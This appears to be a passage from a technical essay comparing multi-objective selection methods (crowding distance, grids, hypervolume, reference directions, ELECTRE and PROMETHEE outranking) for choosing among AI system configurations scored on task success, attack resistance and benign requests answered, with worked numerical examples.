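Designers can shrink the front by measuring fewer objectives. For 100 candidates, going from ten independent objectives to three cuts the front's expected size from 94 to 14. Objectives are often partly redundant. *Identifying Properties of Real-World Optimisation Problems through a Questionnaire* (2020) reports a survey of 45 real optimisation problems, in which 53 percent of those with more than one objective had correlated objectives. The paper suggests that designers may be able to reduce the number of objectives by detecting such correlations or by learning which objectives the decision maker prefers.

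In the running example, "benign requests answered" looks like a good objective to drop. It ranks the configurations almost exactly as task success does, and without it the front still consists of A, B, C, D and F. NSGA-II would also make a more balanced choice. With only two objectives left, it would select A and D for the two extreme positions and give the third place to C instead of F.

But the correlation holds for these six configurations and may not hold for later ones, so an objective that is redundant in this generation may be needed to prevent a bad outcome in the next. Suppose the next configuration scores 84 on task success, 81 on attacks resisted and 30 on benign requests answered. If the third objective has been dropped, this configuration dominates B, which scores 84 and 80 on the other two, and the search would replace B with a system that refuses 70 percent of benign requests.

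Merging objectives seems safer than dropping them, since every test still counts towards the total. Safety tests are natural candidates for merging. Suppose the "attacks resisted" score is the average of three tests of equal size, covering jailbreaks, malicious instructions hidden in web pages, and attempts to extract private data.

| Configuration | Jailbreaks | Hidden instructions | Data extraction | Average | Minimum |
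|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 98 | 97 | 45 | 80 | 45 |
| E | 78 | 78 | 78 | 78 | 78 |

When the three tests are averaged into a single objective, B still dominates E, even though B stops fewer than half of the attempts to extract private data and E stops 78 percent. If the tests were separate objectives, E would be on the front. The average also hides differences in severity, because one blocked jailbreak offsets one leak of private data.

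Using the lowest of the three test scores instead would expose B's weakness and keep E from being dominated, but most improvements would not change that score. If a mutation raised E's jailbreak score from 78 to 95, the minimum would remain 78, and the search would not favor the new version.

Keeping the tests separate makes the front larger. With five independent objectives instead of three, the expected front grows from 14 to 44 candidates out of 100, and from 3.7 to 5.3 out of six. In practice, the front grows less when the tests rank the candidates in nearly the same order, so there is little to gain from merging them. Merging tests that disagree can shrink the front considerably, but it does so by discarding candidates like E.

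Designers who merge the tests anyway can at least record the individual results. Whoever chooses the system to deploy can then see B's score of 45, although E may no longer be available at that point.

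## Thinning a large front without stated preferences

When most candidates are non-dominated, which ones survive depends mostly on the rule for thinning the front. Several alternatives to crowding distance also work without a decision maker's preferences, but each has settings, such as a box width or a set of directions. These settings can determine whether a search keeps a balanced configuration like B or one like D, which refuses half of all benign requests.

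### Changes to the tie-break

The smallest change to NSGA-II replaces only the random choice among candidates that tie on crowding distance. Doerr, Ivan and Krejca (2024), in *Speeding Up the NSGA-II With a Simple Tie-Breaking Rule*, group the tied candidates by score vector. If s places remain and there are a groups, the algorithm takes up to s/a candidates from each group, rounded down, and fills any remaining places at random. Suppose 12 places remain for 24 tied candidates, of which 20 share one score vector, three share another and one has its own. A random draw would lose that last candidate half the time. The balanced rule always keeps it, because it takes four, three and one from the groups before filling the rest at random.

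Doerr and colleagues proved that this version of NSGA-II covers the front of OneMinMax and two other standard test problems in polynomial time for any fixed number of objectives, unlike ordinary NSGA-II. In their experiments, balanced tie-breaking took about ten times as long as random tie-breaking, but only 15 percent as long as non-dominated sorting.

The rule helps only when candidates have identical scores. No two of the six configurations do, so NSGA-II would still keep A, D and F. The rule also would not prevent NSGA-II from discarding an isolated candidate with a misleadingly small crowding distance, because it would do so before any tie arises.

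SPEA2, the second version of the strength Pareto evolutionary algorithm, addresses that problem by using actual distances between score vectors. When the front is too large, it removes the candidate whose nearest neighbour is closest, breaks ties by the distance to the second-nearest neighbour, and repeats. In the running example, A and F are closest, 6.2 points apart. SPEA2 removes F because its second-nearest neighbour is nearer than A's. B and C are then closest, 14.1 points apart, and it removes B for the same reason. This leaves A, C and D.

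*Proven Approximation Guarantees in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) gives the first mathematical proof that these distances can work better than crowding distance. On OneMinMax, a simple version of SPEA2 finds the best possible approximation of the front in polynomial time. SPEA2 also balances copies much as the tie-breaking rule does. *Improved Runtime Guarantees for the SPEA2 Multi-Objective Optimizer* (2025) shows that if μ places are available for k distinct non-dominated score vectors, each vector keeps at least μ/k copies, rounded down, or all its copies if it has fewer.

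Exact duplicates can still make a search with a small population very slow. *SPEA2+* (2026) recounts a result for the problem with two optimal solutions that both dominate all the others. If the population is small relative to the square root of the string length and the algorithm keeps duplicates, the search takes exponential time because copies of the first optimum it finds take over the population. Searches over AI systems also use small populations, so they should discard copies before selection. Identical prompts are easy to detect, but prompts that give the same instructions in different words are harder.

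### Epsilon-dominance and grids

Epsilon-dominance relaxes Pareto dominance by ignoring small deficits. Candidate X additively ε-dominates Y if uⱼ(X) + ε ≥ uⱼ(Y) for every objective j. A simple archive adds a new candidate only if no member ε-dominates it, and then removes any members that the new candidate Pareto-dominates.

With ε set to 10 points, B ε-dominates A, C, E and F, because its largest deficit against any of them is 10 points, to C on attacks resisted. It does not ε-dominate D, which scores 19 points higher on attacks resisted. If B arrives first, the archive ends up with B and D. If C arrives first, it excludes B, D and E, and the archive ends up with C and whichever of A and F arrives earlier. The order in which candidates arrive can therefore determine which trade-offs the archive keeps.

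A grid archive reduces this dependence by dividing the objective space into boxes. It compares boxes by Pareto dominance, discards the contents of dominated boxes and keeps one candidate in each remaining box. With boxes 10 points wide, starting at zero, A's box dominates F's and B's dominates E's. C's box dominates D's because their scores for attacks resisted, 90 and 99, fall in the same band and C is in a higher band on the other two objectives. The archive keeps A, B and C, whatever their order of arrival. Some other grid archives apply Pareto dominance to individual candidates instead and, when full, discard a candidate from the most crowded box.

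With k bands per objective and m objectives, an archive that compares boxes holds at most k^(m−1) candidates. If two boxes differ on only one objective, one of them dominates the other, so each combination of bands on the remaining m − 1 objectives contributes at most one box. For ten bands, the limit is 10 candidates with two objectives, 100 with three and a billion with ten. Beyond a few objectives, the boxes must be very wide to keep the archive small.

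### Hypervolume contribution

The hypervolume of a set of candidates is the volume of objective space they dominate, measured from a fixed bad point r. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Popular MOEAs Are Popular*, define a candidate's contribution as

Δ(X) = H(S) − H(S without X),

where H(S) is the hypervolume of the whole front. SMS-EMOA, an algorithm built on this measure, creates one new candidate per generation, sorts the pool into fronts and removes the member of the last front with the smallest contribution.

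With two objectives, each contribution is the area of a rectangle. If the objectives are task success and attacks resisted, the front is A, F, B, C, D, ordered from highest to lowest task success. B's rectangle is 6 points wide, because B completes 84 percent of tasks and C completes 78 percent. It is 18 points high, because B resists 80 percent of attacks and F resists 62 percent. B therefore contributes 6 × 18 = 108, while F contributes only 1 × 2 = 2.

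To reduce the six configurations to three, the algorithm would first remove E, the only dominated one, and then F. The remaining contributions depend on the bad point:

| Configuration | Bad point (0, 0) | Bad point (50, 50) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 × 60 = 360 | 6 × 10 = 60 |
| B | 6 × 20 = 120 | 6 × 20 = 120 |
| C | 18 × 10 = 180 | 18 × 10 = 180 |
| D | 60 × 9 = 540 | 10 × 9 = 90 |

The algorithm drops B when the bad point is at zero and A when it is at 50. B and C contribute the same amount in both cases because their neighbours bound their rectangles on both sides. The rectangles for A and D extend to the bad point, so lowering it enlarges them and makes the algorithm more likely to keep the ends of the front.

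With all three objectives, the algorithm again keeps A, C and D when the bad point is zero, but it keeps A, B and C when the bad point is 50 on every objective. D answers exactly 50 percent of benign requests, so it dominates no volume above that second bad point, and the algorithm removes it first.

Computing hypervolume takes much more computation as objectives are added. A simple exact method divides the objective space into cells at every candidate's scores and adds up the volumes of the dominated cells. For 32 candidates, it checks up to 32,768 cells with three objectives, but about 10¹⁵ with ten. Faster exact methods exist, but their running time also grows exponentially with the number of objectives. With three objectives and a few dozen candidates, the calculation takes negligible time.

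### Reference directions and Chebyshev subproblems

NSGA-III sorts candidates into fronts as NSGA-II does, but thins the last front using a fixed set of directions. It rescales each objective using estimates of the best and worst values, then attaches each candidate to the direction closest to its score vector. To fill the remaining places, it repeatedly picks the direction with the fewest survivors, among those that still have candidates left, and adds that direction's nearest candidate.

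For m objectives, the usual directions are all the vectors (a₁/p, …, aₘ/p) where the aⱼ are non-negative integers that sum to p. Opris and colleagues give the number of directions as the binomial coefficient C(p + m − 1, m − 1). With p = 12, there are 13 directions for two objectives, 91 for three and 293,930 for ten, so a search with ten objectives must use a much coarser set.

The following example simplifies the rescaling by setting the lowest score on the front to 0 and the highest to 1. With three directions, one for each objective, NSGA-III keeps A, D and F, the same candidates as NSGA-II. Adding the three directions halfway between pairs of objectives changes the result to A, C and D. A, B and F all lie closest to the direction that balances task success with benign requests, and NSGA-III keeps A because it is the nearest of the three. It keeps C because no other candidate shares C's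 closest direction.

MOEA/D, short for multi-objective evolutionary algorithm based on decomposition, does not sort candidates into fronts. It splits the problem into many single-objective subproblems, each with its own weights, and keeps one candidate for each. A common scoring rule is the weighted Chebyshev distance,

g(X) = maxⱼ wⱼ(zⱼ − uⱼ(X)),

where zⱼ is the best score found so far on objective j. The algorithm breeds a new candidate from those held by neighbouring subproblems, and the child replaces any neighbour's candidate that has a larger distance. *Understanding the Co-evolutionary Solution Exchange of the MOEA/D* (2026) finds that sharing candidates over the smallest possible radius already gives the best possible speed-up in its analysis of OneMinMax.

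Suppose there are three subproblems, each giving one objective three times the weight of the others. The best scores are 90, 99 and 95. B wins when the extra weight is on task success, with a distance of 19 to E's 24. C wins when it is on attacks resisted, and B wins when it is on benign requests. The three places therefore go to only two candidates, B twice and C once.

If the extra weight is 20 instead of 3, the winners are A, D and F. So MOEA/D can return either balanced candidates or specialists, depending on how far apart its weight vectors are. It compares each new candidate with only a few neighbours, so each update takes little computation even with many objectives. But to cover the possible trade-offs evenly, it needs as many weight vectors as NSGA-III needs directions.

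### Proofs that dominance needs a second rule

A designer who distrusts these devices could keep every non-dominated candidate instead, but selecting by dominance alone can be very slow. In *Why Dominance Is Not Enough*, Li and colleagues describe a result by Dang, Opris and Sudholt (2025) about an artificial problem with only two points on its front, where almost all pairs of candidates are incomparable, meaning that neither dominates the other. On this problem, any algorithm that selects by dominance alone, and whose mutations and crossovers treat zeros and ones alike, needs exponential time with high probability. NSGA-II, NSGA-III and SMS-EMOA find both points in expected quadratic time.

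Li and colleagues object that such results rely on newly designed problems and require the algorithm to find the whole front. They therefore studied LargeFront, an established problem in which every string of n bits is optimal and the front is exponentially large. A good approximation needs only n/2 + 1 strings, one for each possible number of ones in the first half. Earlier work had shown that GSEMO, which selects by dominance alone, needs at least 2^(cn^(1/4)) evaluations to find one with high probability, for some constant c > 0.

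Four algorithms with a second selection rule provably need only on the order of n² log n evaluations: NSGA-III, SMS-EMOA, SPEA2 and a version of NSGA-II that recomputes crowding distances after every removal. Once one of these algorithms finds a string with a given number of ones in the first half, it always keeps at least one such string. For NSGA-III, this guarantee starts only after it has found both ends of the front. The populations must be large enough, at least n/2 + 1 for SMS-EMOA and 2n + 3 for NSGA-III.

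The SMS-EMOA proof also requires the bad point to lie some distance below the lowest possible score on both objectives. If the bad point were at the lowest score, the strings at the ends of the front would contribute no hypervolume. D likewise contributed none when the bad point was 50, although a designer of AI systems may want to drop such a candidate.

The positive results for NSGA-III also depend on having many directions and a large population. With enough directions, candidates attached to the same direction must have identical scores, so a sufficiently large population never loses a non-dominated score vector. For the three-objective OneMinMax, Opris and colleagues set p, which determines the number of directions, to about 10.4 times the string length, roughly half of what an earlier proof needed. With 40 bits, this still requires about 87,000 directions to protect a front of 441 points.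 The guarantee does not cover an agent search with a population of 32. Opris's *Towards a Rigorous Understanding of the Population Dynamics of the NSGA-III* describes the theoretical understanding of the algorithm as limited despite its success in experiments.

*Near-Tight Runtime Guarantees for Many-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms* (2024) gives more encouraging results for many objectives. It covers GSEMO, SMS-EMOA, SPEA2, NSGA-III and the balanced version of NSGA-II on four standard problems. Most of its bounds grow only in proportion to the size of the largest set of mutually non-dominated score vectors, whereas earlier bounds grew roughly with the square of the front's size. But that set grows quickly with the number of objectives. For OneMinMax with 40 bits, it has 41 members with two objectives, 441 with four and 59,049 with ten.

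These proofs concern whether an algorithm finds and keeps a wide range of trade-offs. They give a reason to use some second rule, but not to prefer any particular trade-off.

### Preferences inside neutral rules

Dominance does not determine which three of five non-dominated candidates to keep. If the selection rule has no explicit weights, its settings determine which three remain. The table shows the effect of changing one setting at a time, with all three objectives in use.

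| Method | Setting | Configurations kept |
|---|---|---|
| Grid archive | Boxes 10 wide, starting at 0 | A, B, C |
| Grid archive | Boxes 10 wide, starting at 5 | B, C, D, F |
| Hypervolume | Bad point at 0 | A, C, D |
| Hypervolume | Bad point at 50 | A, B, C |
| NSGA-III | Three directions | A, D, F |
| NSGA-III | Six directions | A, C, D |
| MOEA/D | Extra weight of 3 | B, C |
| MOEA/D | Extra weight of 20 | A, D, F |

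Shifting the grid by five points brings D back because 90 and 99 then fall in different bands. Halving the width of the bands for attacks resisted, without shifting the grid, would do the same. Someone could make either change without considering whether a system that refuses half of all benign requests is acceptable. D's survival depends on the setting for every method in the table except NSGA-III, which keeps D in both cases.

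The scale of the safety score can matter even more. Suppose the designers report attacks resisted as a fraction from 0 to 1 but leave the other scores as percentages. The front stays the same, because dominance doesn't depend on scale. But under MOEA/D with an extra weight of 3, the largest possible shortfall on safety is less than half a point before weighting. The winners of the three subproblems change from B, C and B, which resist 80 to 90 percent of attacks, to A, A and F, which resist 60 to 62 percent.

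Dividing each shortfall by that objective's range of scores in the pool prevents this error and restores B, C and B as the winners on either scale. But the range depends on the most extreme candidates in the pool. If the configuration that refuses every request, with scores of 0, 100 and 0, again replaces E, the ranges for task success and benign requests widen, so losses on those objectives count for less. The winners become C, D and C, so D enters the population even though the configuration that caused the change wins no subproblem.

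Hypervolume selection avoids part of the scaling problem. Multiplying all safety scores by ten, along with the bad point's safety coordinate, multiplies every contribution by ten and leaves their order unchanged. As with crowding distance, a nonlinear change of scale can still alter the result. Designers might report the same performance as the average number of attempts an attacker needs for one success, instead of the percentage of attacks resisted. If attempts are independent, this average is 2.5 for A, 5 for B, 10 for C and 100 for D. If the bad point in the two-objective example is a system that completes no tasks and fails on the first attack, A contributes 6 × 1.5 = 9 and B contributes 6 × 2.5 = 15 after F is removed. The algorithm therefore drops A and keeps B, C and D, whereas on the percentage scale it kept A, C and D.

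Choosing survivors at random would remove these settings, but the result would still favour the trade-offs that the search generates most often. If mutation produces over-cautious agents more often than balanced ones, a random sample will contain more over-cautious agents.

Comparing the algorithms on standard problems does not identify a neutral rule either. In his talk *Fair Performance Comparison of Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms*, Ishibuchi warns that different experimental settings can easily produce clearly different results. He illustrates this with results on two collections of test problems, DTLZ and DDMOP.

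Some settings matter less when there are more places. With five places instead of three, NSGA-II, NSGA-III and SMS-EMOA would all keep A, B, C, D and F, because the whole first front would fit. The grid starting at zero would drop D and F however many places there were, and MOEA/D would still keep only the winners of its subproblems.

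## Selection by outranking

The choice of reference point or reference directions affects which trade-offs survive, but few decision makers could say how to set either. Outranking methods use settings that are easier to discuss: how much each objective counts, which differences are too small to matter, and how large a shortfall is unacceptable. Configuration X outranks Y if, ignoring negligible differences, X is at least as good as Y on objectives with enough combined weight, and X does not fall too far behind Y on any objective.

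Bernard Roy and his colleagues devised the first outranking method, ELECTRE, in the mid-1960s to help companies choose new activities, after a weighted sum had caused problems. ELECTRE has since grown into a family of methods. *The Outranking Approach and the Foundations of ELECTRE Methods* (Roy, 1991) gives the definitions that most of them share.

### Concordance and veto

Each objective j has a weight wⱼ, an indifference threshold qⱼ and a veto threshold vⱼ, and the weights sum to 1. An objective supports the claim that X is at least as good as Y if X scores higher, or lower by no more than qⱼ. The concordance index adds up the weights of the supporting objectives:

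c(X, Y) = Σ wⱼ over all j with uⱼ(X) ≥ uⱼ(Y) − qⱼ.

In a simple version of ELECTRE, X outranks Y if

c(X, Y) ≥ s, and uⱼ(Y) − uⱼ(X) ≤ vⱼ for every j,

where s is the required concordance. Roy requires s to be above 1/2 and suggests values from 3/5 to 4/5 in practice. If X trails Y by more than vⱼ on any objective, that objective vetoes the claim, whatever the other scores are.

These weights work differently from those in a weighted sum. Roy compares them to numbers of representatives in a vote. An objective contributes its full weight whether X is ahead by one point or by forty, so a large lead on task success cannot make up for a loss on safety.

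*Electre Methods* (Figueira, Greco and colleagues, 2010) compares a weighted sum with outranking, using two options scored on four equally weighted criteria. The first scores 9.5, 9.5, 8.1 and 5.4, and the second 8.3, 8.3, 7.3 and 8.5. The first has the higher weighted sum, 8.125 to 8.100, although it is 3.1 points behind on the last criterion. Raising the second option's 7.3 to 7.5 reverses the order. With a veto threshold of 3, the first option cannot outrank the second, and with an indifference threshold of 1, the 0.2 increase on the third criterion does not affect the concordance in either direction.

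### Outranking among the six configurations

Suppose the decision maker chooses weights of 0.35 for task success, 0.40 for attacks resisted and 0.25 for benign requests answered. The indifference threshold is 5 points on every objective, the required concordance is 0.6, and the veto thresholds are 30, 15 and 30 points.

A is ahead of B on task success and benign requests, whose combined weight of 0.60 is just enough. But A resists 20 percentage points fewer attacks than B, and the limit is 15, so A does not outrank B. In the other direction, B is ahead on attacks resisted and only 4 points behind on benign requests, which gives a concordance of 0.65. Its largest deficit is 6 points, on task success, which is within the limit, so B outranks A.

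The table shows the results of the same test for every pair of configurations on the first front. Each cell shows whether the row's configuration outranks the column's, with the concordance in brackets.

| | A | B | C | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | vetoed (0.60) | vetoed (0.60) | vetoed (0.60) | yes (1.00) |
| B | yes (0.65) | – | yes (0.60) | vetoed (0.60) | yes (0.75) |
| C | no (0.40) | no (0.40) | – | yes (0.60) | no (0.40) |
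| D | no (0.40) | no (0.40) | no (0.40) | – | no (0.40) |
| F | yes (1.00) | vetoed (0.60) | vetoed (0.60) | vetoed (0.60) | – |

X strictly outranks Y if X outranks Y and Y does not outrank X. B is the only configuration that no other strictly outranks. A and F outrank each other because they differ by at most 5 points on every objective, so the method is indifferent between them. Neither B nor D outranks the other, so they are incomparable. *Differentially Private Rankings via Outranking Methods and Performance Data Aggregation* (2025) distinguishes indifference, where both options are equally acceptable, from incomparability, where there is no reason to decide either way.

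Filling three places requires a ranking. A simple one gives each configuration a net score, the number of configurations it outranks minus the number that outrank it. B scores +3, C scores 0, and A, D and F score −1 each. B and C, which crowding distance discarded, therefore survive, and A, D and F tie for the third place.

The vetoes matter more here than the weights. Without them, A, B and F would each score +2, C would score −2 and D −4. The search would keep A and F, which resist only about 60 percent of attacks, even though attacks resisted has the largest weight. Both do well on two of the three objectives, which is enough for a majority.

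Equal weights would produce the same table of results, because any two objectives together reach 0.6 and no single one does. The rule therefore amounts to "two out of three, subject to vetoes". Small changes can still alter the result when the combined weight of two objectives is close to 0.6. If the weight on attacks resisted rises to 0.45 and the others fall to 0.32 and 0.23, task success and benign requests no longer reach 0.6 together. B then stops outranking C, and C stops outranking D. The net scores become +2 for B, 0 for C and D, and −1 for A and F, so D, the safest configuration, takes the third place. Giving safety more weight thus brings D in all at once rather than gradually. Raising the required concordance from 0.60 to 0.61 has the same effect.

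Figueira and colleagues consider ELECTRE better suited to problems with more than five criteria, up to about twelve or thirteen. With more criteria, more coalitions are possible, so the weights can have a more gradual effect.

### Why dominance should come first

Including E changes the ranking. With all six configurations, the net scores are +3 for B, +1 for E, 0 for C, −1 for A and D, and −2 for F. E ranks second although B dominates it. The differences between B and E are only 2, 2 and 3 points, which fall within the indifference thresholds, so each outranks the other.

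Selecting E may be acceptable to someone who believes that differences of 2 or 3 points are noise. But if the scores are accurate, selecting E wastes a place, as it did under the weighted sum. Removing dominated candidates first avoids this, and the thresholds then affect only the choice among the remaining candidates.

Outranking can also eliminate candidates that dominance cannot, such as the configuration that refuses every request, which NSGA-II would keep. D strictly outranks this configuration because D is only 1 point behind on attacks resisted and far ahead on the rest. C also strictly outranks it, with a concordance of 0.60 and a deficit of 10.

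This works only while C or D is in the pool. A, B, E and F all score at least 20 percentage points lower on attack resistance than the configuration that refuses everything, so the safety veto stops them from outranking it. A veto limits how far a candidate can fall behind a particular rival, whereas a safety floor sets an absolute minimum.

### Graded outranking and PROMETHEE

With a sharp indifference threshold, a deficit of 5 points counts as full support and a deficit of 6 as none. ELECTRE III softens this with a preference threshold pⱼ, which is larger than qⱼ. Between the two, the objective contributes a fraction of its weight:

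(pⱼ − deficit)/(pⱼ − qⱼ).

Vetoes also become gradual. The discordance dⱼ is 0 for deficits up to pⱼ, rises in a straight line to 1 at vⱼ and stays there. The method then gives the claim that X is at least as good as Y a credibility between 0 and 1:

σ(X, Y) = c(X, Y) × Π (1 − dⱼ)/(1 − c(X, Y)),

where the product covers only the objectives whose discordance exceeds the concordance.

With a preference threshold of 10 on every objective, E has a concordance of 0.60 against C and trails it by 12 points on attacks resisted. The discordance is (12 − 10)/(15 − 10) = 0.4, which is below the concordance, so the credibility remains 0.60. If E trailed by 14 points, the discordance would be 0.8 and the credibility would fall to 0.60 × 0.2/0.4 = 0.30.

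The same change has a larger effect on B and C. C trails B by 6 points on task success and 8 on benign requests, and these criteria now partially support C, raising its concordance from 0.40 to 0.40 + 0.28 + 0.10 = 0.78. B trails C by 10 points on attacks resisted, which earns no partial credit, so its concordance stays at 0.60. At a cutoff of 0.7, C therefore strictly outranks B, which reverses the result under the simpler rule. A decision maker could easily have chosen either rule.

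PROMETHEE, which Jean-Pierre Brans introduced in the early 1980s, also compares candidates in pairs but adds up strengths of preference. For each objective, a function Pⱼ converts X's lead over Y into a number from 0 to 1. The weighted total is

π(X, Y) = Σ wⱼ Pⱼ(uⱼ(X) − uⱼ(Y)).

The positive flow φ⁺(X) is the average of π(X, Y) over all rivals Y, and the negative flow φ⁻(X) is the average of π(Y, X). The net flow is φ⁺ − φ⁻. *Multi-Criteria Decision Making in Chemical and Process Engineering* (2024) states that PROMETHEE I gives a partial ranking and PROMETHEE II a complete one. PROMETHEE II ranks candidates by net flow, while PROMETHEE I compares them on each flow separately and leaves two candidates incomparable when the flows rank them in opposite orders.

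The table uses the same weights and two different preference functions. The "step" function is 0 for leads up to 5 points and 1 above that. The "graded" function rises in a straight line from 0 at 5 points to 1 at 20 points.

| Configuration | φ⁺, step | φ⁻, step | Net flow, step | Net flow, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.388 | 0.300 | 0.088 | −0.074 |
| B | 0.500 | 0.350 | 0.150 | 0.214 |
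| C | 0.450 | 0.550 | −0.100 | 0.203 |
| D | 0.400 | 0.600 | −0.200 | −0.268 |
| F | 0.363 | 0.300 | 0.063 | −0.075 |

The step function keeps A, B and F, the same three as ELECTRE without vetoes. PROMETHEE has no veto, and under a step function a lead of 30 points on attacks resisted counts no more than a lead of 6. The graded function gives more weight to large safety leads, which moves C from fourth place to second. A then takes third place, ahead of F by less than 0.001. With the step function, PROMETHEE I would not rank B above A, because B has both a higher positive flow and a higher negative flow than A.

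Roy argues that PROMETHEE's relations are not, strictly speaking, outranking relations, although he acknowledges that the two have much in common. The difference matters for safety because in PROMETHEE, enough strength on other objectives can compensate for a serious weakness on one. A designer who wants to prevent this has to add a separate constraint.

### Evolutionary algorithms built on outranking

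An evolutionary algorithm can sort its population by outranking instead of Pareto dominance. The non-outranking sorting genetic algorithm (NOSGA) of Eduardo Fernandez and colleagues does this. *An Ontology of Preference-Based Multi-objective Metaheuristics* (Li, Yevseyeva and colleagues, 2016) describes NOSGA as a search for candidates that no other candidate strictly outranks, which form a subset of the Pareto front.

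In the example's first front, that subset contains only B. Removing B leaves A, C and F as the next layer, and D comes last. Sorting this way would fill the three places with B and two of A, C and F, excluding D, which was in a three-way tie on net score.

Fernandez, Lopez and colleagues (2011) describe the successor, NOSGA-II, in *Increasing selective pressure towards the best compromise in evolutionary multiobjective optimization*. The method maps a problem with any number of objectives onto one with two objectives in strict order of priority. The best compromise is the solution that does best on the first objective, with ties broken by the second. A procedure modelled on NSGA-II searches for it.

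*Preference Incorporation into Many-Objective Optimization* (Rivera, Coello Coello and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar pair of objectives in an ant colony algorithm. For each solution, the algorithm minimizes the number of others preferred to it and maximizes the number it outranks. "Preferred" here includes Pareto dominance, so B is preferred to E even though the thresholds make them equal. Outranking appeals to people who work with many objectives because the counts still separate candidates when nearly all of them are non-dominated.

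The ant colony algorithm, IO-ACO, creates new solutions from an archive of good ones instead of breeding parents. For each new solution, it picks an archive member at random, favouring higher-ranked ones, and samples every variable from a normal distribution centred on that member's value. It then ranks the old and new solutions together and keeps the best. The method suits continuous variables, such as the numbers in an adapter, but would need a different way of generating variations for prompts or code.

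IO-ACO also accepts ranges in place of exact parameters. Suppose the weights in the example could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.40, 0.35 to 0.45 and 0.20 to 0.30, and the required concordance anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65. Because the weights must sum to 1, B's concordance over C lies between 0.55 and 0.65, and its concordance over A between 0.60 and 0.70. The algorithm computes how credible it is that each concordance meets the requirement:

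(highest concordance − lowest requirement)/(width of concordance range + width of requirement range).

This gives 0.50 for B over C and 0.75 for B over A. The cutoff must be at least 0.5, so the decision maker can see that B's advantage over C only just meets the minimum and would not count under any higher cutoff.

### What the ant colony experiments found

Rivera and colleagues tested IO-ACO on 18 mathematical problems, DTLZ1 to DTLZ9 and WFG1 to WFG9, each with 3, 5, 7 and 10 objectives, for a total of 72 cases. They simulated ten decision makers by choosing ten sets of outranking parameters, and ran the algorithm 30 times for each.

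Rivera and colleagues compared IO-ACO with MOEA/D and iMOACO_R, the ant colony algorithm that IO-ACO extends. Neither baseline used the decision makers' preferences. The researchers sampled 100,000 points on each Pareto front and used the outranking model to find the best compromises among them. They then measured how far each algorithm's final solutions were from those compromises, using either the Euclidean distance or the Chebyshev distance, which is the largest gap on any objective. The table gives the number of cases in which IO-ACO was significantly better or worse.

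| Distance to the target region | Against iMOACO_R: better / worse | Against MOEA/D: better / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest solution, Chebyshev | 53 / 11 | 38 / 28 |
| Average solution, Chebyshev | 48 / 14 | 44 / 26 |
| Nearest solution, Euclidean | 51 / 14 | 42 / 27 |
| Average solution, Euclidean | 51 / 12 | 44 / 23 |

The comparison with iMOACO_R is more informative because the two algorithms differ mainly in how they rank solutions. It suggests that the outranking model steers the search. The results for average solutions are less surprising than those for nearest solutions, because an algorithm that spreads its population along the whole front has many members far from any one region.

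IO-ACO's advantage over MOEA/D is modest. MOEA/D was not given the target's location, yet its nearest solution was closer to the target by Chebyshev distance in 28 of the 72 cases. IO-ACO's advantage also did not consistently grow with the number of objectives. By Chebyshev distance, it won nine cases and lost seven with three objectives, and did the same with ten. By Euclidean distance to the nearest solution, it went from ten wins and seven losses with three objectives to twelve wins and five losses with ten.

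The simulated decision makers limit what these results can show. The same outranking model guided the search and defined the target, so a good result means that the algorithm found solutions that fit the model. A real person might still reject them. The baselines were also evaluated against a target they were not given, whereas a person choosing from MOEA/D's final population could apply their preferences afterwards. The nearest-solution measures partly allow for this.

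Rivera and colleagues also describe earlier work on choosing portfolios of projects. In that work, NO-ACO, an ant colony algorithm that uses outranking, reduced problems with many objectives to three objectives. It came closer to the preferred region, with less computation, than algorithms without preferences. Several people worked on both the portfolio studies and IO-ACO, so independent replications would strengthen this evidence considerably.

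### Many parameters

ELECTRE III needs a weight and three thresholds for every objective, plus a credibility cutoff, which makes 13 numbers for three objectives and 41 for ten. Rivera and colleagues say the difficulty of setting these numbers precisely is perhaps the strongest criticism of outranking models, especially when the decision maker is a diverse group or someone who cannot be consulted.

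Roy replies that every method of combining objectives involves arbitrary choices, and that leaving out a threshold does not avoid them. Setting an indifference threshold to zero means any difference counts, which is often harder to defend than a rough positive value. He recommends basing thresholds on how imprecise the scores are.

For AI systems, sampling error is a starting point for setting the threshold. If a configuration passes 80 of 100 test cases, its pass rate has a standard error of 4 percentage points. The difference between two such pass rates has a standard error of about 5.7 points if the test cases are independent, which exceeds the threshold of 5 in the example. Testing both configurations on the same cases usually reduces this error, and using 400 cases instead of 100 halves it.

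To find the weights, Roy has people compare options that differ on only two or three criteria and asks them qualitative questions. The answers give a range of acceptable weights, since he doubts anyone has exact ones in mind. Software for ELECTRE TRI, one member of the family, instead infers weights from examples that the decision maker has sorted into categories.

Roy then recommends repeating the analysis with extreme values from each range and checking which conclusions hold. In the example, B survived with and without vetoes, at a required concordance of 0.60 or 0.61, with the higher safety weight, and under both versions of PROMETHEE, but the other survivors changed. A designer could keep B with some confidence and ask the decision maker about the remaining places.

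Unit errors need a separate check. Reporting attacks resisted as a fraction, which changed MOEA/D's winners, also disables the veto here. If the thresholds stay at 5 and 15, no difference in safety can exceed either one, and the search keeps A, B and F. In ELECTRE, objectives can have different scales, but each threshold must be on the same scale as its objective.

### Non-transitivity

A relation is transitive if it holds between X and Z whenever it holds between X and Y and between Y and Z. Pareto dominance is transitive, but outranking need not be. For example, B outranks C and C outranks D, but B does not outrank D, because the safety deficits of 10 and 9 points add up to 19, which triggers the veto.

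Indifference can also be intransitive. B and E outrank each other, and so do E and C, yet B strictly outranks C. Figueira and colleagues consider this natural, because differences too small to notice individually can add up to a noticeable one. Majority voting can also produce cycles, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. Figueira and colleagues cite Gehrlein's result that with 25 voters and 11 candidates, the probability of such a paradox is 50 percent.

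For a single decision, a cycle may simply tell people that the options are hard to rank. In a search, it can undo progress. Consider a search that holds one configuration and replaces it whenever a new one strictly outranks it, with the weights and thresholds from the example:

| | Task success | Attacks resisted | Benign requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| After one replacement | 86 | 66 | 86 |
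| After two | 92 | 72 | 72 |
| After three | 78 | 78 | 78 |

Each replacement gains 6 points on two objectives and loses 14 on the third, which is within the veto thresholds, so each new configuration strictly outranks the one before. But a different objective takes the loss each time, so after three replacements every objective is 2 points lower and the starting configuration dominates the current one. The search could then repeat the sequence and lose another 2 points on each objective.

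Keeping more candidates makes this less likely, and an archive of non-dominated candidates prevents the loss from being permanent, because it would still contain the starting configuration and would exclude the last one. This is another reason to use outranking alongside dominance, not in place of it.

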